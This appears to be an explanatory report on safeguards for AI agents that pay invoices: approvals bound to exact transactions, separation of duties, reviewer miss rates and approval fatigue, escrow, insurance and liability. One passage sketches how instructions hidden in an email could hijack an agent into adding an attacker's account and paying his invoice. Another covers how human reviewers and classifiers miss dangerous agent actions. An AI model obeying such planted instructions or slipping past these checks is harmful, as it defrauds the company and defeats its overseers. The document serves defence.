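Two-person approval adds a second judgement only if the second person checks the action independently. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, both miss 9%. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the pair still misses 30% and the approval takes up two people's time. Giving them different checks helps. For example, one can call the supplier and the other can confirm that the goods arrived. Requiring a second person also makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal.

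The second check is worth its cost only if the amount is large enough. If a call leaves a 0.05% chance of error, the remaining expected loss on $10,000 is $5, and another $4 check that catches half of those errors saves an average of $2.50. On $50,000, the same check saves an average of $12.50.

The company can also schedule the payment for Thursday, notify the supplier at its old address, and cancel if the supplier objects. The delay leaves time for new evidence to appear after the models read the email. However, the payment goes out if nobody responds, so the thief succeeds if the one person who could object is on holiday. For large amounts, the company should pay only after receiving confirmation.

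With a staged payment, the company sends $100 to the new account first and pays the rest once the supplier confirms that it arrived. This catches mistyped account numbers and limits the first loss to $100. It doesn't catch a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox and replies "received, thanks", so the confirmation has to come by phone too.

The last option is refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a programming agent's actions and is designed never to approve some of them, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take such an action, a user has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. The payments company could treat account access the same way by giving its agent no function for adding users. The owner would then add the new bookkeeper herself, which would take only a few minutes.

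### Approval for one exact transaction

The owner's approval is worth little if the agent can change the payment afterwards. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

In the payments company, the payment software, not the agent, would show the owner the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice. When she approves, the software stores an expiry time and a *hash* of these terms, which is a short code that in practice changes if any term changes. Just before sending the money, it computes the hash *h* again from the actual instruction and pays only if

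$$h(\text{instruction})=h(\text{approved terms}),\quad \text{time}\le\text{expiry},\quad \text{approval not yet used}.$$

If the agent changes $10,000 to $10,500, the hashes differ and the approval lapses. The expiry time matters because between an approval on Monday and a payment on Friday, the supplier might report that someone has hacked its mailbox. The third condition prevents the agent from paying twice on one approval. Tsipursky, who proposed expiring approvals, adds that an approval shouldn't carry over to a later payment just because both fall within one login session. He also recommends a drill in which the agent quietly changes a term after approval, to test whether employees notice and whether the system stops the payment.

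American Express has published a similar design for card purchases. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the customer first approves instructions such as the merchant and a maximum budget. The agent then gets a token that it can exchange for a payment credential, and the system checks the purchase against those instructions. As of October 2026, no live product used the design.

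All of this ensures only that the company sends what the owner approved. If she approved the thief's account number, the hashes match.

### Separation of duties

Whoever proposes a payment shouldn't also approve and execute it, because one deceived or dishonest party could complete a theft alone. PYMNTS warns that an agent with the power to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments removes this old safeguard. An attacker who took control of such an agent through hidden instructions in an email could add his own account, approve his own invoice and pay it. If the agent could only propose payments, he would also have to fool the owner into approving them.

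A small company doesn't need three people for this, because the agent can propose a payment, the owner can approve it, and the payment software can execute it after comparing the hashes. When the owner proposes a payment herself, another person should approve it, since a forged email can fool her too. A second agent that reads the same email is a poor substitute because the email could also fool that agent.

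### Reviewers who miss errors

The cost rule assumed that a reviewer catches every error. Suppose she misses a share *m* of them. A review then costs *c* and leaves an expected loss of *meL*, so the company should skip it only if

$$eL\le c+meL,\quad\text{or}\quad e\le\frac{c}{L(1-m)} .$$

With *m* = 0.3, the earlier $800 break-even rises to about $1,140. It grows without limit as *m* approaches 1, because the review then catches almost nothing.

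Anthropic has measured something close to *m* for its programming agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of its permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the payments company's requests if 98% were legitimate. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

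The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six, or 5%, so they seem to have caught mostly commands the classifier would have stopped anyway. The 5% figure is more relevant to the payments company, whose reviewer sees the requests that the models have already passed.

The table applies these rates to payments, with a 0.5% error rate and a $4 review.

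| Share of errors missed | Break-even loss | Expected loss a review prevents on $10,000 | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800 | $50 | $0 |
| 10% (assumed for a phone call) | $890 | $45 | $5 |
| 30% | $1,140 | $35 | $15 |
| 86% (all dangerous commands) | $5,900 | $6.80 | $43.20 |
| 95% (commands the classifier missed) | $15,500 | $2.60 | $47.40 |

In the last row, the rule would let the $10,000 payment go out without review, even though it still has an expected loss of $50. The company needs to use a better check, limit the loss, or refuse the payment.

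The table's results are probably too pessimistic for payments. Anthropic published the study to support making its classifier the default, the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and approving a command is quicker than reviewing an invoice. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so people do object when they have something substantial to consider, though many of those rejections may have been a matter of taste. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

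### What influences people's approvals

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions approved, of those shown |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40.3% |
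| Approve only what a model escalates | 46.1% |
| Set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules first | 66.8% |

In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third approved $12 travel insurance or a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. These approval rates aren't quite miss rates, because a participant may have approved an action because they liked the idea.

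The second group saw 10 requests instead of 18 but approved no fewer of the unrequested actions, so cutting the number of requests may not be enough to make people careful. The third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant asked. The comparison with that group is weaker because Yan assigned some of its members without randomising.

People in the first group spent about eight seconds on each action and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. If the owner refused genuine invoices at that rate, and each refusal cost $500 as before, she would lose an average of about $30 per genuine invoice, far more than the $4 review. She should therefore call the supplier before refusing an invoice she doubts.

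How closely people watch an agent also depends on their experience with it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people give agents more permissions than the agents need, but become less willing to grant them after an agent makes mistakes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that their monitoring varied with how risky a task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. A payments agent that has gone a year without mistakes may therefore get the least scrutiny.

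The 2025 study also includes a model that predicts whether a user would grant a permission, with 94.4% accuracy on high-confidence predictions. This could save the owner time, but a model trained on her approvals also learns to repeat her mistakes.

Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested the effect of showing reviewers a confidence score. A score could help the owner decide which of 30 requests to read first. But for a payment above the ceiling, the score could do harm, because seeing 0.98 encourages her to trust the models she is supposed to be checking. It seems safer to show her the reason for the review, such as "account number differs from file", and reveal the score only after she has recorded her own judgement.

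The company can measure its own reviewer's miss rate by planting forgeries that the payment software will stop even if she approves them. If she catches 18 of 20, her estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. But the company gets only about 24 real requests of this kind a year, so planting 20 among them would make nearly half the requests forgeries, and she would probably be more alert than usual.

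### What review costs

The figure Pan cited for human oversight, 70% to 75% of variable running costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. McKinsey presents it as typical of customer-service work in banking, not as a measurement of one bank's agent, and excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure. For opening new customers' accounts, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs.

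Reviewing 15% of its 200 monthly requests would cost the payments company $120 a month, compared with $800 for reviewing them all. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person. For example, the payments company could ask suppliers to phone before they change banks, which would replace a slow exchange of emails and calls.

In The Business Times, Pan argues that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He accepts that a check may still be needed for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

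### Limiting the loss

The company can also limit the loss from an error instead of lowering the chance of one. The simplest way is to give the agent its own account with a small balance, as Aaron Painter of Nametag recommends in Kiplinger. If the account holds $1,000 and has no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than $1,000 before somebody adds money, however badly the models fail. An automatic top-up would remove this protection. The account also has to stay separate from the one that pays $10,000 invoices.

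Single-use cards apply the same idea to one purchase. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the payments company Stripe issues agents virtual cards for the exact price, so a thief who later steals the number can't spend anything. The card doesn't help if the shop is fake, and payment executives say they have already seen agents buy from fake shops. Merchants also complain of higher fees and more complicated returns. Some banks want more control, and PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that customers have given their card numbers to.

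In *escrow*, a third party holds the money until the seller meets agreed conditions. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) applies this to agents that book travel and other services with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. The money is held for a limited time, and then either the seller collects it or the buyer gets a refund. The protocol is still a draft, written by employees of a company in this business.

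Escrow works well against a seller who never delivers. It may not stop the forged change of bank details, because the real supplier has already delivered the goods and the thief is only redirecting the payment. A condition such as "goods received" would release the money to the thief. The condition has to be that the account belongs to the supplier, which takes a phone call or a similar check to confirm.

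### Insurance and guarantees

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) combine escrow with insurance in *Quantifying Trust*. The group includes researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and the startup T54. Hua told Lichtenberg (2026) that "probability is not a guarantee" in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the user and the agent's provider first sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee and the test for success. The fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms the result. If the agent has to handle the user's own money, an *underwriter* can offer to insure that money. The underwriter sets a premium and may require the provider to deposit collateral. In one example, a user who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars pays a premium of 20 cents, and the provider deposits $1.

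When the user's assistant is itself an agent, the system can release the money only with

$$\text{the assistant's approval}\ \wedge\ (\text{the user's approval}\ \vee\ \text{the underwriter's approval}),$$

and only if the amount and destination match the agreement. The assistant therefore can't release the money alone. But the underwriter can stand in for the user here, and an underwriter probably doesn't know whether a supplier has changed banks. If the agreement contains the thief's account number, the destination matches.

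With *p* for the estimated chance of failure, *M* for the money at risk, *D* for the collateral and λ for the underwriter's margin, the premium in the group's simulation is

$$\text{premium}=p\,(M-D)(1+\lambda).$$

For a $10,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of error, no collateral and a 30% margin, the premium is $65. If a $4 call cuts the chance of error to 0.05%, the premium falls to $6.50, for a total cost of $10.50 including the call. Insurance makes most sense for the errors that remain after the call, especially for a company with only $12,000 in reserve, which one wrong payment could ruin.

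Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no margin, 45% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up in debt. With a margin of 100%, only 13% bought cover and losses fell by 24%. Users' losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk and charged too little. The simulation counted these users as repaid even if the underwriter had run out of money, but real claimants couldn't count on being paid in that case. The researchers didn't fit the simulation to real failure rates, so the results illustrate how price and solvency interact but can't predict how much a company would save.

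American Express has promised to cover mistakes that AI agents make when buying with its cards. The cover applies only if a registered agent sent the customer's approved instructions and made a purchase that deviated from them, according to the company's *The next generation of commerce*. The customer must first try to return the goods. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". Kiplinger describes this cover as already available, but American Express words it as a future commitment and hasn't published the full terms.

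The cover is for agents that disobey their owners, but an agent that pays a forged invoice could be following its instructions exactly. According to Musat (2026) in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud instead of agent error. The cover is for US credit cards, so it wouldn't help with a $10,000 bank transfer.

### Who bears the loss today

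The table shows the usual position in the United States, as Mondaq explains it.

| Payment | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account, by an agent with the consumer's credentials | The consumer, even if the agent exceeded its instructions |
| Consumer credit card purchase, by an agent with actual or apparent authority | The consumer, but in practice the merchant if the consumer successfully disputes the goods or their delivery |
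| Company's payment order, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | The company |

A customer can have a claim against the bank if it ignored a notice that the agent no longer had permission, or broke its own security procedure. The law is much less clear about claims against the agent's provider, which depend on the contract, what the user asked for and what records exist. A user can't count on repayment, but Lichtenberg's claim that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses the money is too sweeping.

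Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September 2026 that the allocation of liability is "unclear and inefficient" and that disputes don't involve everyone in the chain, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The payments company should assume that it will bear the loss on its transfers unless its contract with the agent's provider gives it a claim.

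### Where compensation can't replace prevention

Even a generous insurance policy pays only after the harm is done. A company that loses $10,000 on Monday may be unable to pay wages on Friday if the insurer is still examining the claim. Some harms also have no agreed price, such as the defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm that Hua and colleagues mention. If the agent cancels the wrong customer's order, the company's insurance won't get the goods to that customer on time.

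Account access is the hardest case, because the loss can keep growing while insurance normally has a limit. In the earlier example, an intruder took $500 a day. A policy with a $25,000 limit would cover the first 50 days of theft, but he could keep stealing until somebody removed him.
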